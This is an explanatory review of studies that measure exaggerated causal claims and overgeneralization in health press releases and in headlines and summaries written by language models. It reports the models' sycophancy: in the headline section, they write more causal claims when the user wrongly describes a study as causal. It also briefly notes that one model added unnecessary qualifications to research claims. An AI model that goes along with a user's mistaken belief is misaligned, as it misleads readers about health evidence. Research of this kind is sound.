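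In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) attempted a randomized trial with nine UK press offices and 312 press releases. Before each release was published, they randomly chose whether to suggest wording that matched the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show causation, both, or an irrelevant change such as "drink" for "beverage". News outlets covered 55% of the releases, whether or not the researchers had suggested wording that matched the evidence.

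That result is less informative than it looks because the trial compared press releases that were nearly alike. Many drafts were already cautious, and press offices could reject the suggestions. In the final versions, 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups that received these suggestions, compared with 82% in the other groups. The explicit statements differed more between groups. They appeared in 40% of press releases where the researchers had suggested them and 17% elsewhere, and coverage was 53% and 56%, respectively. When Adams and colleagues instead compared press releases by their final content, those with such a statement received more coverage (66% against 52%), but this comparison was not randomized.

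Bratton and colleagues describe one experiment that held the study constant. Trainee journalists judged press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat, and neither seemed to affect which stories they chose. They said they chose mostly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. This is the best-controlled evidence against the common assumption that exaggerated press releases attract more coverage, although trainees in an experiment don't face the pressures of a newsroom.

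### What happened after the first results

Press officers paid a lot of attention to the 2014 paper, which gave the Cardiff researchers a chance to see whether measuring exaggeration might reduce it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from January to June 2015, just after the paper appeared, with those from the same months of 2014. The releases came from the 20 universities and the BMJ, which had published the 2014 paper. Software removed mentions of the year so that coders would not know which period a text came from.

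The researchers counted only "can cause" and direct causal wording as overstatement, and they excluded studies whose articles already used such wording. Among the remaining 98 press releases, the rate of causal overstatement fell from 28% (95% CI 16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%). The rate in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, but this drop was not significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that one would expect a drop of about this size if press releases influence the news, because journalists tone down some overstated press releases and exaggerate some accurate ones.

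The study had no comparison group of press offices that hadn't heard of the paper. A similar analysis of the 2011 press releases gave a rate of 19%, between the two later figures, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. The trial by Adams and colleagues offers some further evidence of change. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the participating offices' press releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat about causation. During the trial, over 30% of the drafts they submitted had one before the researchers suggested any changes. But these offices had volunteered and knew that researchers were reading their work.

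Together the two studies show that press offices can write more cautiously, and they make it plausible that feedback helped. They don't show that readers were better informed. A press office can improve its score by changing "reduces" to "may reduce", but this helps readers only if they understand the two phrases differently.

### The journal article as a baseline

The main objection to the Cardiff method is that the journal article may overstate the evidence. Sumner and colleagues assumed that pressure to publish leads authors to make the strongest claims they can justify, so a stronger claim in a press release is probably exaggerated. If they are right, the method misses some exaggeration but rarely finds it where there is none.

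Comparing a press release with the study behind it may miss a lot of spin that was already in the study. Bratton and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of 168 articles reporting correlational evidence made causal claims. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, used a trained classifier on the conclusions of 91,933 abstracts and found causal claims in 31.7%. The classifier looked only at wording, so some of those claims may be justified.

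Wang and Yu also found that the baseline depends on who writes the article. Causal claims were more common among less experienced authors and smaller teams, even after adjustment for journal, topic and study design. Their estimates imply that the odds of a causal claim were nearly twice as high for teams in Italy as for teams in the United States. The same sentence in a press release could therefore count as an exaggeration of one team's article but a faithful report of another's, even if both teams had equally strong evidence.

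An article can also be too cautious. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cite. In 27.2% of statements, the guideline used stronger causal language than the study. The paper notes that this isn't necessarily a mistake. A single study may justify only "associated with", while the wider evidence justifies more.

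The alternative is to judge each claim against the study's methods. Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) did this in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared* for the 50 health studies most shared on Facebook and Twitter in 2015 and 64 media stories about them. Two reviewers with training in causal inference independently assessed each study's design, its statistical methods and how widely its results applied, and a third reviewer then made the final judgment. Only three of the 50 studies provided strong evidence of causation.

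The reviewers considered the causal language too strong in 34% of the academic papers and 48% of the media stories. In 55% of the stories, the language was stronger than in the paper, so exaggeration occurred in both the papers and the reporting. Comparing the stories only with the papers would have missed the exaggeration in the papers themselves. The sample can't show how common overstatement is in research generally, because people may be more likely to share studies with bold claims.

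Expert judgment of this kind is slow and inconsistent. Each reviewer spent three to six hours per study, and the two initial reviewers agreed on the strength of a paper's causal language only 47% of the time. The scale had three levels, so two people choosing at random would agree a third of the time. The Cardiff method is easier to apply consistently, but it measures only fidelity to the source's claims.

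### Whether readers notice the wording

The seven causal levels depend on differences in meaning that readers may not notice. In earlier experiments that Bratton and colleagues describe, readers consistently treated direct causal statements and "can cause" as stronger than the rest, but they did not consistently rank "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with". These readers would therefore not consistently see an exaggeration in a press release that changes "associated with" to "might increase".

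Grouping those three phrases together lowers the rate of exaggerated causal claims in the 2011 university press releases from 33% to about 19%, but the strong association between press releases and news remains. Bossema and colleagues adopted a five-level scale for this reason, but later research on headlines written by language models uses four levels.

Even careful wording can suggest causation. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave people sentences with invented terms, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben", so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. When participants had to choose a causal direction, 87% chose Themaglin as the cause. In a further experiment, participants could also answer that a third factor explained the association. Most still chose a causal reading when the sentence mentioned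 a change in risk or probability. With plain "associated with", 47% chose one. No answer option let people say they couldn't tell, which is the right response, so the experiment may overstate how firmly they believed in a cause.

Explicit caveats may work better than careful verbs. Adams and colleagues report that, in other experiments, readers of news stories with caveats rated the researchers as less confident but were just as interested in the story.

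The topic of a study may affect whether readers interpret its results as causal more than the wording does. Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, randomly varied the wording of study results shown to students in a university statistics course. Stronger wording led to more causal interpretations, but the differences between topics were much larger. People may readily accept a causal explanation that fits what they already believe, so two summaries with the same causal code can leave readers with very different impressions.

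## Causal claims in headlines that models wrote from correlational studies

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, reduced the Cardiff causal codes to four levels and trained software to apply them to thousands of press releases. Their scale classifies "linked to" and "associated with" as correlational, and "can cause" and "causes" as direct causal. In two studies from 2024, human coders applied the scale to headlines written by language models.

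The table applies the scale to four invented headlines about the survey of retired teachers, which found only a correlation between gardening and sleep.

| Level | Headline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | "A look inside retired teachers' gardens" | Mentions no relation with sleep |
| Correlational | "Gardening linked to better sleep" | States a relation without a cause |
| Conditional causal | "Gardening may improve sleep" | Causal verb, softened by "may" |
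| Direct causal | "Gardening improves sleep" | Causal verb with no doubt |

The scale measures only causal strength, so "Gardening linked to better sleep" counts as correlational even though it overgeneralizes. The scale also misses some implied claims. One of the 2024 studies gives "Googling 'Wart'? Georgia's Biology Teachers Might Hold the Answer!" as an example of a headline that makes no claim. By that standard, "Sleeping badly? Your garden might hold the answer" would probably also count as making no claim, although many readers would take it as advice.

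### How often the headlines claimed a cause

*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) tested the headlines that OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 100 abstracts about spurious correlations, in which unrelated things happen to rise and fall together. One abstract linked UFO sightings in Utah to the number of US patents. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with the same models and 1,000 such abstracts. Because a causal reading of these correlations is almost never right, the coders could treat every causal headline as an overstatement without assessing each study's methods.

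In both studies, the prompt told the model to act as a journalist at a major US media outlet. In the larger study, the researchers also used a prompt that told the model to act as a senior researcher reporting its own findings on a university website. The table gives the share of headlines that made a causal claim.

| Model | Journalist, 100 abstracts | Journalist, 1,000 abstracts | Researcher, 1,000 abstracts |
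|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 35% | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | lowest of the three | 17.5% | 12.9% |

The rates for 1,000 abstracts combine conditional and direct causal headlines. This hides an important difference, because readers take "causes" as a stronger claim than "might cause". A model that wrote only conditional headlines would therefore mislead people less than one that wrote the same number of direct ones. Nearly all of Gemini's non-causal headlines were correlational (70.7% of the total as a journalist and 67.7% as a researcher), which leaves about 1% or less of the total with no claim.

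Carro and colleagues expected the researcher role to produce more cautious headlines. In that role, the share of causal headlines was about five percentage points lower for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude, but two points higher for Gemini. Carro and colleagues compare Gemini's increase with the finding that universities exaggerate more than journals do. Yu and colleagues found exaggeration in 25.3% of university press releases and 16.7% of those from journal publishers. But with 1,000 headlines per role, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

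The coders agreed well, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.84 across the two studies. Yu and colleagues had reached a kappa of 0.95 on sentences from real press releases. Headlines full of puns and questions may be harder to classify.

### When the user has already made the mistake

A model may overstate a finding that the user has misunderstood because of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. To measure this, Carro and colleagues ran their 100 abstracts again with a prompt in which the user claimed to be a journalist and wrote that an experiment had "uncovered a fascinating and unexpected causal relationship". The abstracts still reported only correlations. The rate of causal headlines under the original prompt served as a baseline, so any increase would suggest sycophancy.

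All three models wrote more causal headlines with the mistaken prompt. The paper reports an increase of 17% for GPT-4o-Mini and moderate increases for the other two. It is unclear whether the 17% means percentage points, which would raise GPT-4o-Mini from 35 causal headlines in 100 to about 52, or a proportion of the original rate, which would raise it to about 41. An increase of 17 headlines is probably real, but an increase of six could be chance. Either way, the original 35 make up most of the total, so sycophancy explains the smaller part of GPT-4o-Mini's overstatement. Claude wrote fewer causal headlines with the mistaken prompt than either of the other models wrote without it.

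However, the original prompt wasn't neutral, because it described the source as a "recent scientific experiment". People run experiments to find causes, but all the abstracts were observational. Some of the overstatement that looks unprompted may therefore be a response to the word "experiment". The prompts also differed in other ways. For example, only the original one asked for a concise headline accessible to a broad audience.

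A model isn't always wrong to accept what the user writes, since a journalist may have read the whole paper while the model has only the abstract. When a prompt wrongly calls a correlational study causal, the best response is probably a correlational headline with a short note that the abstract doesn't support a causal one. A cleaner test would use three versions of one prompt that differ only in whether they call the study correlational, call it causal, or don't mention its design.

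### A warning in the abstract

Some of the 1,000 abstracts stated that "correlation does not imply causation", others used causal language, and the rest did neither. Carro and colleagues compared the headlines that models wrote for each group to see whether the warning reduced causal claims.

The warning in the abstract seems to have made little difference. When Claude wrote as a journalist, 85.7% of its headlines were correlational if the abstract contained the warning and 84.1% if it contained neither the warning nor causal language. When GPT-4o-Mini wrote as a researcher, 59.2% of its headlines were correlational with the warning, slightly worse than the 61.6% with causal language.

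Causal language in the abstract had a larger effect on the other two models. It lowered Claude's share of correlational headlines from 85.7% to 71.7%, and Gemini's share in the researcher role from 72.8% to 61.6%. The paper gives the same two figures for Claude in both roles, so one pair may be a copying error.

These comparisons are between different abstracts, and those with a warning may have made more far-fetched claims, or been more cautious throughout, than those without one. The researchers could have tested the warning's effect directly by adding it to a random half of the abstracts.

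If an abstract already claims a cause, a causal headline repeats the abstract's error. The two headline studies count this as exaggeration, but the Cardiff coders would not. The rates in the headline studies therefore include both overstatement that the models added and overstatement that they copied. To fix the problem, an evaluator would need to know how much of each there was.

### The comparison with press officers

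Both headline studies compare the models with a human rate of 22% from Yu and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues describe Claude's 17.5% as lower. The two figures come from the same scale but measure different things.

Yu and colleagues found causal claims in 1,391 of 6,244 human-written press releases about observational studies. They counted only direct claims, not conditional ones, because scientists often speculate about causes when they propose further research. They also excluded any paper whose own conclusion used causal language. Their classifier checked the headline first and checked the next two sentences only if the headline made no claim. The rates for models include conditional claims and abstracts with causal language.

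Counting conditional claims would probably raise the human rate considerably. Of the 2,076 press release sentences that Yu and colleagues coded by hand, 27.4% were direct causal and 13.7% were conditional causal. The models may therefore compare better with press officers than they do in the published figures. But the press officers were writing about real health research, so even counting both groups' claims the same way wouldn't settle whether models or press officers overstate more.

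### Joke papers and catchy headlines

The abstracts came from Tyler Vigen's website of spurious correlations. Vigen (2024) explains in *spurious scholar* that he compared 25,156 variables with one another, picked out accidental correlations and had a language model draft a research paper about each. He prompted it to write papers that "look real but sound silly". The UFO abstract that Carro and colleagues reprint is from one of these papers, *Interstellar Innovation* (2024), which is labeled as AI-generated. The headline studies describe their material as research abstracts, but the models were apparently summarizing deliberately silly abstracts written by another model.

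Spurious correlations do have an advantage as test cases. If a model writes that coffee prevents strokes, the claim may come from other research in its training data, and it may be true. Nobody has evidence that films starring Will Smith generate electricity in Kosovo, so a model that makes that claim can't have based it on other research.

The disadvantage is that a model may recognize the joke and continue it. The coders classed "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" as direct causal, which is correct under the rules, but few readers would believe it. Causal headlines about plausible findings could do more harm, and models might write them more often. A causal link between gardening and sleep fits what people already believe, and sentences like "gardening improves sleep" are common in the text that models learn from. But models may equally write more soberly about sober abstracts.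 The 2024 rates therefore can't be applied to ordinary health research, where the rates could be higher or lower.

The prompt encouraged overstatement by asking for a "catchy and engaging headline" that would capture attention and spark curiosity, though it also mentioned journalistic honesty. A headline has no room for the caveats that might follow in an article, but it can still avoid a causal claim, since "linked to" is hardly longer than "improves". To separate the effect of the role given to the model from that of the short format, researchers would need to ask for a plain one-sentence summary of the same abstracts.

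Results from the larger study are another reason not to treat the rate of causal headlines as a general measure of how well a model handles causation. Carro and colleagues also showed the models lists of patients in which a medicine made no difference to recovery, and asked them to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 0. The average ratings were 75 for GPT-4o-Mini, 43 for Claude and 34 for Gemini, so Gemini did better than Claude on this task despite writing more causal headlines. The scale may have inflated all three ratings, because the models had to reply with only a number and may avoid the ends of a scale.

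### What is known about newer models

All three models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best ones. No published study appears to have applied the same hand coding to headlines from models released in 2026, so the current rate of causal overstatement on this scale is unknown. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested the same three models and used only the patient lists.

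The closest newer test measures how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty.

| Model | More certain than the source | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
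| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Newer models still change the strength of findings, but they don't all exaggerate. News stories by journalists about the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, although the journalists may have had more than one sentence of information about each study. Belem and colleagues found that the rewritten sentences' shorter length did not fully explain why they sounded more certain. Certainty differs from causal strength, however. "Scientists have discovered that gardening is linked to better sleep" sounds surer than "our results suggest an association", but both are correlational.

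The wording of a request can greatly affect how cautious a model is about causal claims. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, correlations between companies' use of AI and their results. When the prompt called for academic scrutiny, the models withheld causal judgment in 92% to 100% of responses. When it asked for practical advice about the same correlations, they did so in only 7% to 18%. After a follow-up message asked them to reconsider the causal relationships, they became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases. Some of this gap comes from the test's design, since a request for scrutiny invites caveats. Still, it suggests that testing a model with requests for catchy headlines reveals little about how it would summarize a study for a careful reader.

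A request can also push a model toward too much caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. According to checks against the full papers, most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were unnecessary. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the model added almost no unsupported qualifications.

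## Overgeneralization in 4,900 summaries written by chatbots

Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten language models for plain summaries of real studies, without giving them a role or asking for anything catchy. Most of the models made broader claims than the texts they summarized. How serious this is depends on what the score counts, and much of the score depends on verb tense.

The source texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from four medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and half from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, working back from December 2023. The full articles reported clinical studies in the same medical journals, and each had a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for doctors.

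Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers added six newer ones in March 2025. They varied the prompts and settings and repeated some tests, which produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles. They preregistered the study, and the coders agreed closely, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95.

### Three codes and two scores

The coders looked only at claims about results and checked them for three features. The table gives an example of each from the paper.

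| Code | Source text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Disinformation harmed "participants' climate change beliefs" | It "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| Present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them |
| Action-guiding | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

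A text counts as generalized if at least one of its claims about results fits any of these codes, and as restricted if none does. Hedging doesn't affect the classification. The coffee summary counted as generalized even though it began "The results suggest".

Peters and Chin-Yee then calculated two scores. The first, the net rise, is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized sources. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized. When Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarized them in response to a simple prompt, 89 of its summaries were generalized, a net rise of 69. The second score is the number of new overgeneralizations, which are generalized summaries of restricted sources. LLaMA 3.3 produced 71 of these. The net rise is lower by two because LLaMA 3.3 also turned two generalized abstracts into restricted summaries.

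The paper gives both scores as percentages of all the abstracts. But an abstract that is already generalized can't become newly generalized, so LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts it could have, or 89%.

### Results for the ten models

The next table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized under each of three prompts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary. The systematic prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The researchers used some models through a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model, and others through the chat websites that most people use.

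| Text | Access | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | API | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | API | 51 | | |
| Claude 2 | API | 19 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | Chat | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Chat | 41 | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 | API | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat | 40 | | |
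| DeepSeek | Chat | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The most widely quoted figure from the study, 73%, is the net rise for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press release from Peters's own institution, Utrecht University, describes it as the share of cases with "inaccurate conclusions". But the coders judged only whether a summary was broader than its source, so the study didn't measure how many conclusions were inaccurate.

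The Claude models stayed closest to the sources. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that these models showed no tendency to overgeneralize, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there was no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 generalized summaries, while only 20 of the original abstracts were generalized. Its estimated odds ratio was about 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.95 to 5.5. ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41 generalized summaries, and the paper lists it among the six models that did overgeneralize, with a p-value of 0.047. Only five models would meet the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the methods section sets for this analysis.

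Models also made the opposite error, narrowing a source's claims, which the paper calls undergeneralization. This was much rarer, but only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts could be narrowed, while 80 could be broadened. The following table divides each count by the number of sources in which the change was possible. All figures are for the simple prompt. They cover all 200 abstracts for the four older models and the 100 medical abstracts for the newer ones.

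| Model | Restricted sources broadened | Generalized sources narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 of 92 (25%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 of 92 (45%) | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| LLaMA 2 | 43 of 92 (47%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
| Claude 2 | 10 of 92 (11%) | 13 of 108 (12%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
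| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Most of the models still broadened claims far more often than they narrowed them. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both at about the same rate, so their changes look more like noise than a bias toward broad claims. A model with a net score near zero can still be unfaithful. Claude 2's net change was −3, but it changed the scope of 23 texts.

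The older models rarely turned a descriptive claim into a recommendation. With any one prompt, each did so in 1 to 10 of 200 summaries (0.5% to 5%). Across the eight combinations of model and prompt in the table, they removed advice 58 times and added it 40 times. The published tables don't give these counts for the newer models. Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated advice in 18% of 462 university press releases from 2011, or 40% of those to which their advice code applied, but their finer scale also counted advice that had only become more direct.

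### The comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with summaries written by experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalized conclusion, but the models' summaries were. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70).

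Both the paper and Utrecht University describe this as "nearly five times" as likely, which misreads the odds ratio. If 40% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 76% for the models, not quite twice the share. The error is larger for LLaMA 3.3, whose summaries of abstracts the paper describes as 39 times more likely to be generalized. The share of generalized texts rose from 20% to 89%, which is about four and a half times as high.

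The odds ratio of 4.85 is also an average over very different models. It combines six sets of 100 summaries, three of which came from repeated tests of ChatGPT-4. The odds ratios for each set range from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through the API, to about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison included no Claude or LLaMA models, so the study doesn't show how Claude's summaries compare with an expert's.

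The experts were also an unusually careful group, since they were writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers have stronger incentives to exaggerate. Nobody has applied these three codes to press releases and model summaries of the same articles, so the models may overgeneralize less than a typical university press office.

### Prompts and temperature

The accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). Five of the six models that received all three prompts generalized most often with the accuracy prompt. DeepSeek's generalized summaries of medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Its generalized summaries fell from 31 to 24, and its new overgeneralizations fell from 14 to 8. That drop is small enough to be due to chance.

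Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that asking a model for accuracy may backfire, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that the request leads a model to write a longer or more formal summary. One present-tense claim is enough to make a text count as generalized, so a longer summary is more likely to count even if each sentence is worded as carefully. Counting claims instead of whole texts would show whether length matters.

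The study tried only one wording of the accuracy request. Rollwage, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought that a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results. The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall, but it raised DeepSeek's count from 46 to 68 and lowered LLaMA 3.3's from 89 to 76. Users therefore can't assume that a phrase that helps with one model will help with another.

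Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, had a larger effect. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable word. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If 60% of summaries were generalized at 0.7, for example, about 26% would be at 0. This may be because the most probable summary of a past-tense source is also in the past tense, and randomness occasionally introduces a present-tense verb. People who use the chat websites usually can't change the temperature.

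### How much of the score is tense

The paper's table for the older models lists the total number of new overgeneralizations and the number of shifts of each type. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the total equals the number of shifts from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, both are 41. The eight totals for undergeneralization likewise equal the number of shifts from present to past tense.

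Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations such as "should be considered" normally are too. A text therefore counts as generalized exactly when it contains a present-tense claim about results, and the codes for generics and recommendations add no further texts to the total.

LLaMA 2 introduced a generic in 53 summaries, but the total for new overgeneralizations was 43. In at least ten cases, then, the source already contained a present-tense claim and the summary added a generic that the source lacked. The total left out these summaries, even though they were broader than their sources.

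Under the score, "Weekly gardening is associated with less poor sleep among the retired teachers in the survey" would count as generalized because of "is", even though it names the group. "Gardening improved the teachers' sleep" would count as restricted, although it claims a cause that the survey did not show.

One abstract used in the study, about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The paper gives this as an example of a change in tense, but the change from association to cause is more serious.

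Some summaries broaden the original claim substantially. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar in young people over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". It dropped the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added a claim about safety. This summary counts once in the total, as does the coffee summary, where hardly anything changed except the tense.

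If the score depends mainly on tense, it also depends heavily on the journals' style. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. Subtracting the medical summaries from the older models' totals shows that, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced 91 generalized summaries of the multidisciplinary abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo 88, Claude 2 86 and LLaMA 2 83. There was almost no net rise, partly because only 12 of these abstracts were left to broaden. The overgeneralization in the older models' results therefore comes almost entirely from medical abstracts, and the published counts for the newer models cover only medical abstracts.

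It is also unclear how much tense affects the way readers interpret a finding. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025), 101 adults read 18 real health headlines in one of three forms: generic ("Exercise helps teens"), past tense ("helped teens") or with a qualifier ("helps some teens"). They rated how important the finding was, guessed how many people had taken part, and estimated how widely the result would apply. Findings seemed slightly less general with "some" than in the generic form, but the past tense made no detectable difference. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mixed group of laypeople and experts did read past-tense claims more narrowly.

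One of the main remedies that Peters and Chin-Yee propose is for developers to add a hidden instruction to summarize results in the past tense. A model that obeyed would score almost perfectly because of how the score is defined. Its readers might still get the same impression, and "dulaglutide was effective and safe in young people" would still leave out the doses and the 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee have made their coded claims public, so other researchers could calculate separate scores for generics, tense and advice. A score for generics alone would be closer to what most people mean by overgeneralization.

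### Whether newer models are worse

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models overgeneralize more. However, the older models' results in the table all came through the API at a temperature of 0.7, while five of the six newer models ran on chat websites. A chat website may add its own instructions to the user's prompt, and its temperature is usually unknown. The newer models' higher scores could therefore be partly due to the websites.

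The summaries of full articles offer some evidence that overgeneralization depends on whether a model is used through the API or the chat website. ChatGPT-4 ran on GPT-4 Turbo at the time, so the researchers in effect tested one model both ways. Its odds ratio relative to the expert summaries was about 2.1 through the API and about 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 in three tests on the website. These estimates are imprecise, but all three from the website are higher than the one from the API.

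The best-controlled comparison is between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3. The researchers ran both through the API at the same temperature, with the same simple prompt and the same 100 medical abstracts. The number of generalized summaries rose from 51 with LLaMA 2 to 89 with LLaMA 3.3, and the method of access can't explain the increase. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o are also fairly comparable, because both ran on the chat website and summarized the same full articles. ChatGPT-4o's odds ratio relative to the experts was about 17, well above any of ChatGPT-4's.

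Other pairs fit the trend less well. ChatGPT-4.5 was newer than ChatGPT-4o but wrote fewer generalized summaries of the medical abstracts (41 versus 65). Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a research preview and suggest that developers had not yet fully tuned it to please users. Claude's count rose from 19 in Claude 2 to 31 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they treat the family as consistently faithful. Claude 2 ran through the API and the other two ran on the chat website, so only the two Sonnet counts are directly comparable.

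There is good evidence that LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o did worse on this measure than the models they replaced, but it doesn't establish that models generally get worse over time. It also isn't a strong reason to follow the paper's suggestion of using older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for summaries, because an older model may make more mistakes of kinds that these codes don't detect.

### The source text as a baseline

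Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are often justified. Science would be of little use if nobody could generalize from a sample, and the public wants to know what results mean for them now. But they judge summaries against the source text because they think a user who asks only for a summary should get one. By that standard, a claim that the source didn't make is a fault even if it is true.

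In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that abstracts are the most cautious and compressed part of a paper. Authors use the discussion section to explain what their results might mean, and readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. On this view, many of the coded shifts are ordinary interpretation, and the study can't distinguish them from real exaggeration.

The objection holds for the coffee summary, but it is less convincing for dulaglutide, where readers lose facts they would need to judge the finding. The results for full articles also weaken it. The models could draw on the whole paper, and the articles themselves were one of the baselines, yet the models' summaries still had 6.7 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion (95% CI 4.2 to 10.7). Users also want different things from a summary. A doctor who asks what a trial found needs to know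 the trial's limits, while a student who asks what a paper is about may prefer the broader point.

*SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts in machine learning and language processing from before and after researchers began using language models, and found that hedging language had declined by 22.8%. The comparison can't prove that the models caused the decline. If abstracts become less cautious, a model's summaries judged against them could look more faithful in a later test even if the model hasn't changed. Comparing models over time therefore requires using the same set of abstracts, as in the LLaMA comparison.

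### Tests of later models

No published study appears to have applied the three codes to models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the source, and found that the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. Grawitch notes that this was an informal check on a single article, so it is only a hint that the published rates may be out of date.

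Research on related kinds of overstatement suggests that the ranking of models may have changed. Belem and colleagues tested longer texts with a Claude 4.5 model as their example of high distortion of certainty and GPT-5.4-nano as their example of low distortion, which fits their results for the larger Claude and GPT models. These results concern certainty rather than scope, so they don't contradict the earlier finding about Claude, but they make it risky to rely on Utrecht University's advice to choose Claude for summaries, which is based on models from 2023 to 2025.

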